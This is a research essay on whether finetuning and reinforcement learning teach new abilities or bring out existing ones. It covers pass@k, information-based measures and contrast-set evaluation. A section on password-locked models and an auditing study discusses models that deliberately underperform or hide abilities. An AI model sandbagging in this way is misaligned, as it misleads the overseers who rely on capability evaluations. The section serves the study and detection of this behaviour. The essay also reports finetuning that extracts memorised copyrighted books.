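A model that has learned a skill should be able to apply it to new cases, even though learning one founder's name doesn't help it work out another's. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested this by changing the rules of two tasks after training. In one, the model must combine the values of four playing cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model follows written directions through city streets. It learned to give its moves as compass directions, but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

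They gave Llama 3.2 Vision 11B some supervised finetuning, then trained one copy with more of the same and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the percentage of card games the models solved, or of navigation steps they took correctly, under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting point | More supervised finetuning | Reinforcement learning |
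|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Supervised finetuning made the model worse under the new rules in every case, and reinforcement learning made it better. The same happened when the rules stayed fixed and the images changed. Reinforcement learning on routes in New York raised the share of routes the model completed in other cities from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent, while supervised finetuning lowered it to 11.1 per cent.

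The title overstates the card results, since the better model still failed 85 per cent of games under the new rule. During reinforcement learning, a program also checked each attempt and reported the result, and the model could try again. Performance under the new rule improved by 6.0 points with up to ten checks per game, but by only 0.5 points with one. Practice at correcting mistakes may therefore account for much of reinforcement learning's advantage.

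Reinforcement learning also needed the supervised stage. Without it, every run on the card game failed because the model rambled and the program could find no answer to score. After too much supervised finetuning, however, the model kept applying the training rule, and reinforcement learning couldn't undo this.

### Narrow prompts and missing steps

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their finetuned models' scores also mostly collapsed when the instructions changed, for example when the prompt replaced the move names "up", "down", "left" and "right" with letters. The researchers then built a test in which the prompt gave the new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded on 93 per cent of these puzzles. It could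 still solve them, but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

Two changes to the finetuning data helped. In one, the researchers named the four moves with different random words in every example, so the model had to read the instructions. In the other, they replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. The table shows Qwen's success rates on Sokoban.

| Training | Familiar puzzles (%) | Moves renamed as letters (%) | Larger grid and two boxes (%) |
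|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 92 | 9 |
| Worked reasoning | 100 | 73 | 28 |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 97 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 76 | 10 |

Training on varied prompts removed the failure on renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles. The model had failed on renamed moves because it relied on a shortcut, which hid an ability it already had. Its failure on harder puzzles looks more like a missing ability, and reducing it took training on worked reasoning. In the card game, Qwen never succeeded with five cards instead of four when trained on answers alone, but it succeeded 29 per cent of the time when trained on worked reasoning with varied prompts.

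This comparison doesn't show that supervised finetuning makes reinforcement learning unnecessary. The supervised models learned from worked reasoning by Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct solutions. Reinforcement learning also did poorly with Llama, which solved only 43 per cent of even the familiar Sokoban puzzles, though it scored 37 per cent on five-card games, against 23 per cent for the best supervised model. For each method, Lin, Sang and colleagues reported the version that did best on average across the tests, including the unfamiliar ones. A developer without examples from an unseen domain can't choose a version that way.

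Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons also gave supervised finetuning too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of reasoning tasks in other fields. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised finetuning on one correct solution per problem matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but not in the other fields. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem, and when the researchers supplied as many written solutions, about 138,000 in all, supervised finetuning did about as well in the other fields. It did better when nine-tenths of the solutions came from the reinforcement-trained model and the rest from a larger one. About 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions had wrong final answers, and including these helped,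 perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were sound.

To explain why the amount of training data mattered, Hou and colleagues had another model label the method used in each solution. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often, and succeeded with them more often, on questions outside mathematics. A theorem about a one-layer network supports the idea that supervised finetuning fails on methods that are too rare in its data. But in that network, pretraining has already linked every clue in a problem to the right answer, so finetuning only has to direct attention to the clues. The theorem therefore describes how finetuning brings out an unused ability and provides little evidence about teaching a missing one.

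Some of their gains in other fields may also have come from formatting answers correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the base model scored 9 per cent and the reinforcement-trained one 46, while a version finetuned on the larger model's solutions scored 1. Guessing would give far more than 1 per cent, so that version probably failed to state its answers in a form the scoring program could read.

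*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that results in other domains can fall and then recover as supervised training on reasoning continues, so researchers who stop training early may wrongly conclude that the skill doesn't transfer. Even training on worked solutions to a toy arithmetic game improved results broadly. But low-quality solutions made results worse, and weaker base models copied the length of the reasoning without the procedure. This benefit from longer training contrasts with Gekhman and colleagues' result, perhaps because a model can apply a procedure, but not an isolated fact, to new problems.

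### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers it has produced itself, so it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are right. If they drew k of the n answers at random, the chance that all k were wrong would be the number of ways to draw k wrong answers divided by the number of ways to draw any k. So

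$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose that 2 of 100 samples are right. Then pass@1 is 2 per cent. At k = 50, the chance of missing both right answers is (50 × 49)/(100 × 99), or about 25 per cent, so pass@50 is about 75 per cent. A benchmark score is the average over all its problems. (The estimator comes from Chen and colleagues' paper on Codex.)

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 9 points higher than the trained version with 128 attempts per problem. The next table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model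 as it trained on 2,000 competition problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. For example, a model that solves each of two problems in 10 per cent of attempts has a pass@1 of 10 per cent and a pass@100 of nearly 100 per cent. If training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, both measures become 50 per cent. The table also shows that the last 300 steps added 16 points to pass@1 on the training problems but only 3 on new ones.

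On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses could explain some of these successes, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had answered correctly. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The programming results followed the same pattern and are harder to explain by luck, since a program must pass every test.

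By the same measure, a student model finetuned on DeepSeek R1's worked solutions beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can expand what a model can solve, whereas the reinforcement learning they studied did not. They limit the claim to current methods and leave open whether much more training would change the result.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) interprets the falling pass@256 scores differently. Once a model can solve a problem occasionally, further training on it barely raises pass@256 but can make the model lose solutions to other problems. The total could therefore fall even if the model had learned to solve some new problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts did become solvable during training, while others stopped being solved. Chance accounts for part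 of this movement, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail all 256 about 60 per cent of the time. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers restricted training updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by strengthening steps the model can already do. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the problem 35 per cent of the time. The original model would probably never succeed in 256 attempts, so the trained model would appear to have a new ability on pass@256, even though the original could already do each step some of the time.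 Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call new. The distinction matters less to someone who needs a single reliable summary of a ruling, since one faithful summary among 256 is of little use without a way to identify it.

### Why the starting point matters

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in most of these reasoning experiments, works by comparing several attempts at the same problem. It adjusts the model in proportion to each attempt's advantage,

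$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts will have at least one success in about 8 per cent of groups. At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, that falls to about one group in 1,250. Training may then effectively never begin, as in Chu and colleagues' runs without a supervised stage.

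A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes an emerging view that the result depends on how close the base model already is to succeeding. On this view, reinforcement learning makes success more frequent on tasks the model can already solve, and may produce new abilities on tasks near the edge of its competence. Ordering the training problems from easy to hard is one way to bring tasks far beyond the model's current ability within reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its full title that this can take a model "beyond the base model".

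Training on worked examples from a stronger model can also add an ability, but it isn't always good preparation for reinforcement learning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a supervised stage helped weak base models but could harm strong ones. It also reports that some of the apparent advantages of other methods over supervised finetuning followed by reinforcement learning came from bugs in a training program. After researchers fixed the bugs, that simple sequence did best.

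The effects of the amount of data and its breadth are hard to separate. Raghavendra and colleagues found steady gains, following a power law, from more examples of a practised skill, but Hou and colleagues' larger datasets also contained more methods. The Sokoban experiment is cleaner evidence for breadth because varying the names of the moves helped without any new puzzles, but this only brought out an ability the model already had. On the harder puzzles, variety helped only when combined with worked reasoning.

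This suggests that reinforcement learning would help the news summariser with court rulings if it sometimes summarised them faithfully and a grader could tell which summaries were faithful. If it almost never summarised them faithfully, developers would first have to supply examples of faithful summaries.

### Narrow finetuning and frontier training

Most of these experiments finetuned a model on a single kind of data. The companies that build the most capable models finetune on a broad mixture, and cloud and Slocum warn against assuming that results from one setting hold in the other. In narrow finetuning, most of what the model does has no effect on the loss, so training doesn't correct odd behaviour elsewhere. The model may also come to represent the training topic too strongly in unrelated contexts. They also suspect that what a model learns from narrow data holds up less well when the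 context changes and carries over less to related tasks.

Good evidence now exists for the second of these effects. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of base and narrowly finetuned models on the first few tokens of random text. They could recover the format and general content of the finetuning data from the difference, even though the text was unrelated to that data. This worked for models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Mixing pretraining text into the finetuning data largely removed the traces.

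The evidence for fragility is more limited. A commenter on the note had worked on models finetuned to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. In a toy comparison, the hiding was easier to undo when it came from finetuning than when the model had learned it from scratch. From this, his best guess was that recovering a hidden ability takes 2 to 10 times as much training as the original experiments suggested.

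These differences make it risky to generalize from the experiments on insecure code and outdated bird names to broadly trained assistants. But *Narrow finetuning is different* also gives reasons not to dismiss such experiments. Customers already train and deploy narrow models using OpenAI's finetuning service, and the later training of frontier models is probably much narrower than pretraining. Another commenter said that every method except pretraining on web text is narrow and that the same problems appear in frontier models. The reply was that this is a matter of degree.

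A summariser finetuned only on news is about as narrow as the models in these experiments, so the warnings apply to it. Its developers could mix ordinary text into the training data, which should help preserve what the base model could do. That might be enough if the base model could summarise court rulings. If it couldn't, ordinary text would not teach it how, and the developers would need rulings with carefully checked summaries, preferably with notes on how to find the outcome. They would also need many different kinds of rulings, or the model might just learn to copy from the last page.

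## How can one tell an unused ability from a missing one?

If a news summariser misreports court rulings, its developers need to know whether it lacks the ability to summarise them or has the ability but doesn't use it. The bad summaries can look the same in both cases. Finetuning the model on a few rulings isn't enough to tell, because if the summaries improve, training could have either taught the ability or brought out an existing one. One way to tell is to compare how much information the training supplied with how much the ability requires. If the training supplied too little information to teach the ability, the model must already have had it.

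### Counting bits

The answer to a question with four equally likely options carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so the answers to 100 such questions carry at most 200 bits. Suppose developers finetune a model on these answers, and its accuracy on 10,000 other questions rises from 25 per cent, the rate for guessing, to 80 per cent. Suppose also that knowing the answer to one question doesn't help with any other.

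To see how much information the new accuracy requires, consider a single test question. At first there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the right option. Once we see the model's choice, that option is right with probability 0.8. If the model's errors fall evenly on the other three, each of those is right with probability 0.2/3. The remaining uncertainty is

$$0.8 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.8} + 3 \times \frac{0.2}{3} \log_2 \frac{3}{0.2} \approx 1.04 \text{ bits}$$

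The model's choice therefore supplies 2 − 1.04 = 0.96 bits. (Uneven errors would leave less uncertainty, so 0.96 is the minimum for 80 per cent accuracy.) Over 10,000 questions, that is about 9,600 bits, 48 times the 200 bits in the training answers. Even if the model used those 200 bits perfectly, its accuracy would rise only to about 32 per cent, so most of the knowledge must have been in the model before finetuning.

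The model can also learn from the training questions. For example, "Which painkiller came from a compound in willow bark?" implies that some painkiller did. Supervised finetuning leaves the question out of the loss, but the question still affects how the weights change. The limit of 200 bits therefore holds only if the developers choose training questions that contain no answers to the test questions. Their choice of questions can also carry information. Picking 100 questions from a pool of a million could in principle convey about 1,470 bits, although a random selection conveys none.

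The same accounting applies to pass@k, because picking the right answer out of 1,024 attempts itself supplies up to 10 bits per problem.

The figure of 9,600 bits also depends on the questions being unrelated, and the questions that test a skill are usually related. Suppose developers finetune a model on 50 rulings labelled "allowed" or "dismissed", and its accuracy on 1,000 new rulings rises from 50 to 95 per cent. If the outcomes were like coin tosses, this would require about 710 bits, far more than the 50 in the labels. But a ruling states its outcome, and a short rule, such as looking for the word "dismissed" on the last page, may find it in most cases. Fifty bits might be enough to pick out that rule. The count is evidence that the model could already recognise the words, but not that it could work out what a court had decided.

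### How much a model absorbs

A label tells a model less if the model already expected it, so counting labels gives only an upper limit. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to estimate how much a model actually learns from its training data. They define the excess description length (EDL) as

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

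where n is the number of training examples. The first term adds up the model's loss on each example just before it trains on that example. With the loss in bits, this is the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who has the same model and trains it in the same way. In the second term, $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The difference estimates how much the model has absorbed that helps it with new examples.

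For example, suppose two models train on 100 four-option questions and both improve from 2 bits of loss per question to 0.5. One improves suddenly after ten questions, so its losses add up to 10 × 2 + 90 × 0.5 = 65 bits, and its EDL is 65 − 100 × 0.5 = 15 bits. The other improves steadily, so its losses add up to about 125 bits and its EDL is about 75. Both end with the same loss on new questions, but the first needed about a fifth as much information to get there. If the labels were random, the EDL would be about zero, because even a model that memorised them would be no better at predicting new ones.

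Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation and teaching to produce different learning curves. When a model already has an ability, each further example should add less than the last. When it must learn a skill with many parts, the amount it absorbs per example may rise at first, because it can't generalise well until it has seen most of the parts. If a skill has 100 parts and each example shows one at random, a model needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. Models also learn the format of the answers quickly at the start, which can obscure the pattern, so the researchers recommend measuring the loss only on the part of the output that contains the answer.

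*Bits That Count* reports experiments with this measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases a single example brought out a large part of the ability. Controlled experiments linked the difference to what the models had already learned. In one that Donoway and colleagues describe, teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand made the later task look like elicitation and cut the information it needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

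A single example can have a large effect because it may only have to select among abilities the model already has. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "2 × 2" or that this is a simple addition problem, and one worked example can show which kind of reply is wanted. Donoway and colleagues go further and claim that a label can carry more information about the underlying rule than the label's own entropy. That can't be true on average, since the mutual information between two variables never exceeds the entropy of either, although one very surprising label can rule out many possible rules.

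Donoway and colleagues point out that EDL doesn't show how a model makes its better predictions. Its test examples also come from the same source as the training data. A model finetuned to summarise news would absorb few bits if finetuning had brought out a real ability to summarise. The same would happen if the model had learned to restate the opening paragraph, which is a simple rule for a model that can already paraphrase.

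Developers can also limit how many of the model's parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully finetuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent.

Finetuning only a few parameters limits how much the model can learn from the training questions. If each parameter is 16 bits, 100 parameters can hold no more than 1,600 bits, whatever the training data contained. Everything else the finetuned model uses was there before. For 10,000 parameters the limit is 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes, so the training could have taught the model more. Part of the recovered performance may also have come from learning how to present an answer.

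### The shortest program that reaches a score

Developers can add information to a model through examples, changed weights or a prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts all of these on one scale by treating each as part of a computer program that uses the model. It defines a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a function S that scores each output. A program P has the average score

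$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[S(x, P(x))\right]$$

The complexity of the task at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the model. $C(T_\delta)$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ without the model, and $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is how much information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. The paper plots the best score it can reach at each program length rather than setting a threshold for "short".

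No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones that worked. Each program contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of an adapter, plus the code to use them. Standard software libraries didn't count towards the length.

Before any adaptation, three pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. The largest, Olmo 3 32B, scored 78.4 per cent when adapted with a program of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, whereas pretraining used terabytes of text. A program of only 4,358 bits brought the same model to 72.2 per cent. If that program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, the prompt took up only about 650 bits, because the code for using a prompt took up 3,704.

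4,358 bits seem too few to hold both English and arithmetic, so the model almost certainly had most of the ability already. This is a judgement rather than a proof, because nobody knows how long the shortest program for school mathematics would be without a model. For unrelated questions, we can calculate the minimum, which is 9,600 bits. The researchers acknowledge that $C(T_\delta)$ is hard to estimate, so they couldn't measure how much information a model contains about a task.

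Long programs are much weaker evidence that a model already had an ability. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, which is enough to replace every weight in the model at 16 bits per parameter. A program that long could have added any ability the architecture allows, so the score doesn't show that the model could already do the mathematics.

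The researchers also compared models at different stages of training. The best mathematics score they could get from Olmo 3 7B was 1.1 per cent with random weights and 67.6 per cent after pretraining. The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, the stage that includes finetuning and reinforcement learning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits raised the score little further. SmolLM3's best score also rose during post-training, from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent.

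The researchers conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and that post-training makes it much easier to reach. This is plausible, but a shorter program doesn't show that post-training taught the model nothing. They measure complexity at each stage relative to the weights at that stage, so anything post-training writes into the weights no longer has to be in the program. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, more than enough to teach a new skill, and the researchers mention that it included training data for the mathematics problems. The higher best score could mean that post-training taught the model something, or that the search on the pretrained model missed some good programs.

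A task's definition includes the distribution of its inputs, so summarising news and summarising court rulings are different tasks even if the instructions and scoring are identical. A very short program, such as "restate the first paragraph", can therefore do well on news without doing well on rulings.

### Books that were not in the finetuning data

The clearest evidence of prior knowledge comes from finetuning a model on data that contain nothing about what it later produces, however large the data are. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, used this approach to test whether commercial models had memorised copyrighted books. They finetuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages in an author's style. One set of models trained only on novels by Haruki Murakami, then received plot summaries of books by 32 other authors.

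To measure recall, the researchers sampled 100 passages from the model for each summary and measured how much of the book these reproduced in runs of at least five words, excluding wording already in the summary. Before finetuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7 per cent of an average book, and never more than 26 words in a row. After training on Murakami, the three models reproduced an average of 49 per cent of the other authors' books, and the longest matching passages exceeded 460 words.

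Murakami's novels don't contain those passages, and a plot summary gives events but not the wording. Luck can't explain them either, because even if each word carried only 3 bits of information, 460 words would hold about 1,400 bits, too many to guess by chance. The models must have memorised the text in pretraining.

The average pools 100 attempts, so it overstates how much a user would see from a single request. About three-quarters of the matching words came from runs of five to nine words. Some of these may be ordinary phrases, although comparisons with unrelated books gave much lower scores. The long runs are much better evidence, and GPT-4o's runs of more than 50 words covered 69 per cent of *Coraline*.

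Llama 3.1 405B allowed a more direct check, because its developers released both the base model and the instruction-tuned version. The base model reproduced up to 92 per cent of a book, while the instruction-tuned version reproduced only 10.5 to 24.5 per cent of the same books. Finetuning the instruction-tuned version on Murakami raised its figure to between 50 and 80 per cent, which suggests that it had not forgotten the books.

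Finetuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels brought out about as much recall of *The Handmaid's Tale* as finetuning on Murakami's, but simple machine-written stories had little effect. Someone who had tried only those stories would have concluded that the models had memorized little of the book. Liu and colleagues think Woolf's novels worked because they were in the models' pretraining data. That may be right, but the simple stories also differ from literary novels in style and vocabulary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

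Recalling a text is also a much simpler ability than summarising one. One can check a memorised passage word by word, and the model must have stored the original to reproduce it, whereas a good summary of a new ruling has no stored original.

### Models that hide a known ability

For most models, nobody knows for certain which abilities they have. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by building models with known abilities. They distinguish exhibiting a capability, which means giving good answers across typical inputs, from possessing one, which means exhibiting it under some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability. For example, it may ask a model to translate as a professional would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. Chen and colleagues' definition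 is broader because it also counts what light finetuning can bring out.

Researchers made a locked model by training a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, the locked model looked like a weak one. They then tried to recover its full performance without the password on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining what is wrong with a piece of code.

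On tasks with long written answers, one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full answer is more informative and harder to memorise. This fits the amount of information in each kind of answer, since a choice between four options carries at most 2 bits and a written solution can carry hundreds.

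Recovery also spread between domains. Finetuning on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password, and recovery also spread between programming and mathematics. It was less reliable across the subjects of the multiple-choice test. If the news summariser had been locked in this way, finetuning on news might well have restored its ability to summarise rulings. But the researchers had trained their models to do badly in all these domains by imitating a weaker model, which may have taught them a single behaviour that was easy to undo everywhere. The behaviour also spread to domains outside the locking data, and finetuning on examples from those domains was not very effective at undoing it.

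Several things prevented full recovery:

- **Poor examples.** When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked model did better than Llama but stayed below its own hidden level, however many examples it received.
- **Examples the model couldn't imitate.** On the task of explaining errors in code, the locked model never quite reached its hidden level with the reference explanations. It did when the examples came from the strong model that it had originally learned from.
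- **Too few successes to reward.** Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance in programming, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that almost never found a right answer. When the locked model produced random tokens by default, reinforcement learning failed.

All these failures involved abilities that the models had. An auditor who didn't know about the password could have mistaken them for missing ones.

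Password-locked models may still make elicitation look easier than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the hidden skills directly, which may have made them easier to reach than an ability a model picked up incidentally in pretraining. Hiding learned through finetuning is also easier to undo than hiding learned from scratch. In their toy experiment, undoing the latter took two to four times as much data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which is about detecting models that deliberately underperform, reports that methods based on further training worked on password-locked models but warns that they might work less well on a model that underperforms because of its own goals or its reasoning about the situation.

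*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an attempt to build harder test cases, using training stages that made the models more resistant to prompting and further training. In these models, the ability must survive the training meant to hide it. If that training destroys the ability, an elicitation method will fail however good it is.

### What a failure shows

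Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. If a model performs well after too little training to have taught it an ability, it already had the ability. If it still performs badly, it may lack the ability, or the prompt, examples or training method may have been unsuitable. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that it is difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, because somebody might still find a prompt that works.

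Attempts to delete knowledge show that a low score can be misleading. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tests methods meant to make a model forget chosen facts without harming its other performance. For facts learned in pretraining, further training recovered at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy with every method tested. If that training didn't itself supply the answers, most of the information must have stayed in the weights. Jain and colleagues' "wrapped" abilities also came back quickly after finetuning had hidden them.

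A method's failure to bring out an ability is still evidence that the ability is missing, and this evidence is stronger if the method usually works when the ability is present. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can summarise court rulings, and tries a method that brings out this ability in 80 per cent of the models that have it. If the method fails, the chance falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent. If the method works in only 30 per cent of such models, a failure lowers the chance only to about 41 per cent. Developers can estimate this success rate using locked models, though the estimate may be too high, for the reasons above. Trying several methods helps less if they all rely on the same poor examples.

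A developer can make a method stronger by training for longer on more data, but success then no longer shows that the model already had the ability. Suppose the developer finetunes the model on 500 summaries of rulings, each 100 tokens long, and the model gives each token a probability of one half on average. The summaries then carry about 50,000 bits of information. Nobody knows how many bits a model that can already read English needs to learn to summarise a ruling, so if it succeeded, the developer couldn't tell from the count alone whether the model had the ability before the training.

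## What tests would show that a finetuned model has really been repaired?

Suppose that after further finetuning, the news summariser does well on news and on the first few court rulings its developers try. It may have learned to work out what a document establishes, in which case it is repaired, or it may have learned a shortcut that happens to suit the documents tried so far. A test helps to distinguish these possibilities only if the two kinds of model would pass it at different rates. In the earlier example, a pass on news left the odds of skill against shortcut at 2.5 to 1, because both kinds of model usually pass. If a skilled model passes a new test 90 per cent of the time and a model with a shortcut passes it 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises the odds to 22.5 to 1.

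### Domains held out before training

Developers can set aside whole domains before finetuning starts and score the finished model on them. A repaired model should do about as well on those domains as on news, after allowing for harder documents. If finetuning has improved only the appearance of performance, accuracy should fall on those domains while the prose stays good.

Fresh documents from a familiar source are a much weaker test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on the training questions of a mathematics benchmark, and another copy on the test questions themselves. They then gave both copies the test and calculated what they call the oracle performance gap,

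$$\text{OPG} = \frac{A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{train}}}{A_{\text{test}}}$$

where $A_{\text{test}}$ is the accuracy of the copy that had practised on the test and $A_{\text{train}}$ is that of the other. Both scored 74.0 per cent, up from 68.8 before training. Across four benchmarks and two sizes of model, the gap never exceeded about 1 per cent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen questions no longer shows much about generalisation. A more favourable interpretation is that reinforcement learning taught the model general habits and gave it little chance to memorise answers. Either way, the model did no worse on new questions from the same source than on the ones it had practised on, so its score on them is weak evidence of how it would do on questions from other sources.

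Averages can hide failures too. The same researchers sorted mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each. Models trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones, while those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. Yet the models' average scores over all five levels were nearly identical. A developer should therefore report results for long rulings separately from those for short ones.

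Choosing a domain by its name can also mislead, because two domains with different names may be much alike. Chen and colleagues grouped 44,785 problems by similarity of meaning and trained on the 2,000 nearest the centre of one group, which let them test at measured distances from the training data. A shortcut can still work in a distant domain. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, where copying the first three sentences already earns high ratings. A famous ruling is a poor test because the model may have learned the outcome from press reports in its pretraining data. Once developers have used a domain to choose between versions of the model, it is no longer held out.

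### Changing one fact

A model can't rely on memory or on the usual form of a document if someone changes a fact and the right answer changes with it. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that test builders edit some of their items in this way. They call the edited versions of an item its contrast set. In one example, a passage describes a secret agent, armed with spy gadgets, who is assigned to stop a villain. A small edit gives the gadgets to the villain instead. When asked who is armed, a model that reads the passage should change its answer, while one that relies on agents usually having gadgets would probably still name the agent.

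The researchers made contrast sets for ten existing tests. They wrote the edits without checking which ones fooled a particular model. Most edits took one to three minutes to write. The table shows four of the results. "All versions right" is the percentage of sets in which the model answered the original and every edited version correctly.

| Task | Original test | Edited items | All versions right |
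|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is favourable | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Answering yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Answering questions that involve numbers and dates | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Deciding which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited items weren't much harder for people. Gardner and colleagues checked their own performance on four of the tests and scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals.

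The last row shows why it helps to count whole sets. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase modifies "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". If the program's errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right about 30 per cent of the time (0.647 × 0.460). It got both right only 17.3 per cent of the time, which suggests that it often gave the same answer regardless of the phrase. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but random errors would not.

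Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't confirm that a model has none, because nobody can write every possible edit. The models they tested are now mainly of historical interest.

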